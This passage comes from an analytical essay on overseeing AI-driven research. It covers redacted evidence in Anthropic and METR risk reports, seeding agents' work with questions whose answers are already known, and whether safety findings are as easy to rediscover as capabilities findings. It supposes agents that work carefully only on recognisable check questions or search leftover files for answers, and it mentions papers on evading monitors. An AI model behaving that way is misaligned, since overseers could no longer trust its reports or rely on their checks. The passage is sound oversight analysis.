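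The case for openness is that the missing evidence bears on the most disputed questions. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are largely hidden, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis that would help outsiders judge whether the speed-up will continue. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

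Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders can miss. Brinsa writes that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

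Outside reviewers can correct the public's understanding even when they can't publish most of their evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as the purpose of giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators hold no equity in the company and publish their conclusions. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures make it harder for a company to remove inconvenient evidence without anyone noticing.

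Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. They may have redacted less because evidence that an agent misbehaved, though embarrassing, seldom helps a rival train a better model, whereas evidence about the pace of research often would.

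Giving the full evidence to a second team of evaluators would help, because two teams independently reaching the same estimate would be more convincing than one. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but wants Congress to see the unredacted version. Companies could also publish the evidence later, once rivals had probably found the same methods. But a fixed delay hides more progress as research speeds up. If the pace doubles, a six-month delay hides as much progress as a one-year delay did before.

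### Known answers as a check on AI research

Hidden results can also help people decide whether to trust an AI system's research. Suppose a laboratory gives its agents 200 questions, and its staff already know the unpublished answers to 30 of them. An agent with a 10% chance of giving a misleading result on each question would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of getting at least one of the 30 wrong. The staff could catch it even if they couldn't judge its work on the other 170.

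The same check roughly measures how often an agent makes honest mistakes. If the agent is right on 18 of 20 known questions, its true rate on similar questions is probably between 68% and 99%. This estimate is enough to decide how much checking the agent's other reports need, but not enough to justify relying on any one of them for something important.

Comparing a report with a list of known findings is also much quicker than reviewing it from scratch. In the Station experiments, Du and Chung could leave most of the comparison to an automated grader, whereas a reviewer without a list would have to assess every claim in a long report.

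The scoring would need to change, though. Du and Chung measured how many of the hidden findings a report contained and didn't lower its score for false claims. That is reasonable in a test of discovery, but for oversight the false claims matter at least as much as the findings, since somebody might act on them. The laboratory would have to count both, as FIRE-Bench does.

The questions with known answers must also look like all the others. An agent that could tell them apart might do careful work on those 30 and careless or misleading work on the rest. ARIA's testers saw agents look for earlier attempts in leftover files, so the answers must be stored where the agents can't reach them. The supply of these questions won't last, because their answers stop being hidden when the discoverers publish them, and scientists want to publish quickly. Journals could help by sharing papers they have accepted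 but not yet published, if the work isn't already online as a preprint.

The check's biggest limitation is that it covers only questions people have answered. If an agent proposes something with no human counterpart, its record on known questions shows that it usually works carefully, but not that the new idea is right. A good record could even mislead if the new ideas come from harder problems. The human answer can also mislead, as with the subliminal-learning pattern that Station's agents and human researchers both reported.

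Somebody therefore has to check the new results directly, and that can take much longer than finding them. Mythos found its AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At that rate, one model working continuously would keep about eight people busy. Cryptographers might be quicker than those two, who weren't experts, but there are few cryptographers to check the work of many models. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

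Anthropic expects this kind of checking to become a bottleneck. It reports that models already find so many software bugs that people struggle to confirm and fix them all, and predicts that academic cryptography will soon have the same problem.

Testing agents on questions with known answers can't replace those checks, but it can help reviewers decide where to focus. If an agent does well on such questions in chemistry but badly in statistics, reviewers can read its statistical reports first.

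### Are safety findings as easy to recover?

Automated research could widen the gap between AI capabilities and safety if AI systems rediscover capabilities findings more easily than safety findings. No rediscovery test seems to have compared the two kinds of findings.

Agents will probably do better at capabilities research than at safety research, because they do best when a score shows them whether they are improving. Capabilities research has many such scores, including accuracy on a benchmark and the number of parameters a model needs, but much of safety research has none. For example, nobody has a formula for how good an explanation is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Du and Chung point out that a complete list of a circuit's weights describes it accurately, but that researchers value an explanation of how the circuit works far more.

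As expected from this argument, Station's agents on the memory task often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of explaining how it works. If agents do the same in a safety laboratory, their managers could end up with better models but few explanations of how those models work.

On the other hand, Station recovered an average of 62.7% of the findings in its three hidden papers, all of which were about understanding how networks work. So current agents can do at least some of the kind of research that safety depends on. None of the papers was about making a model more capable, so there is no capabilities score to compare with that figure. Some safety problems also have a clear measure of success. For example, a monitor for misbehaving agents either catches a planted example or misses it, and agents could probably improve such a monitor much as they improve a benchmark score.

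A direct comparison would be fairly simple to design. Testers would pair safety papers with capabilities papers from the same conference and period, all newer than the models, and give the agents the same budget for each. But they would need about 390 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 55% and 45%. *Reconstruction* had only 120 machine learning papers in total.

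The testers would also have to supply comparable ingredients. Chen and colleagues built their reference lists mainly from academic databases, which often leave out the blog posts and forum discussions where safety researchers publish many of their early results. A model given only the academic references might do worse on the safety papers because it lacked some of the ingredients, even if the findings were no harder to reach.

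Some safety findings would be risky test items. A paper on how an agent could evade a monitor is useful to people who build monitors, but a model later trained on transcripts of the test could learn the method. The testers would have to keep those transcripts out of training data and fix the monitor before they published the paper.
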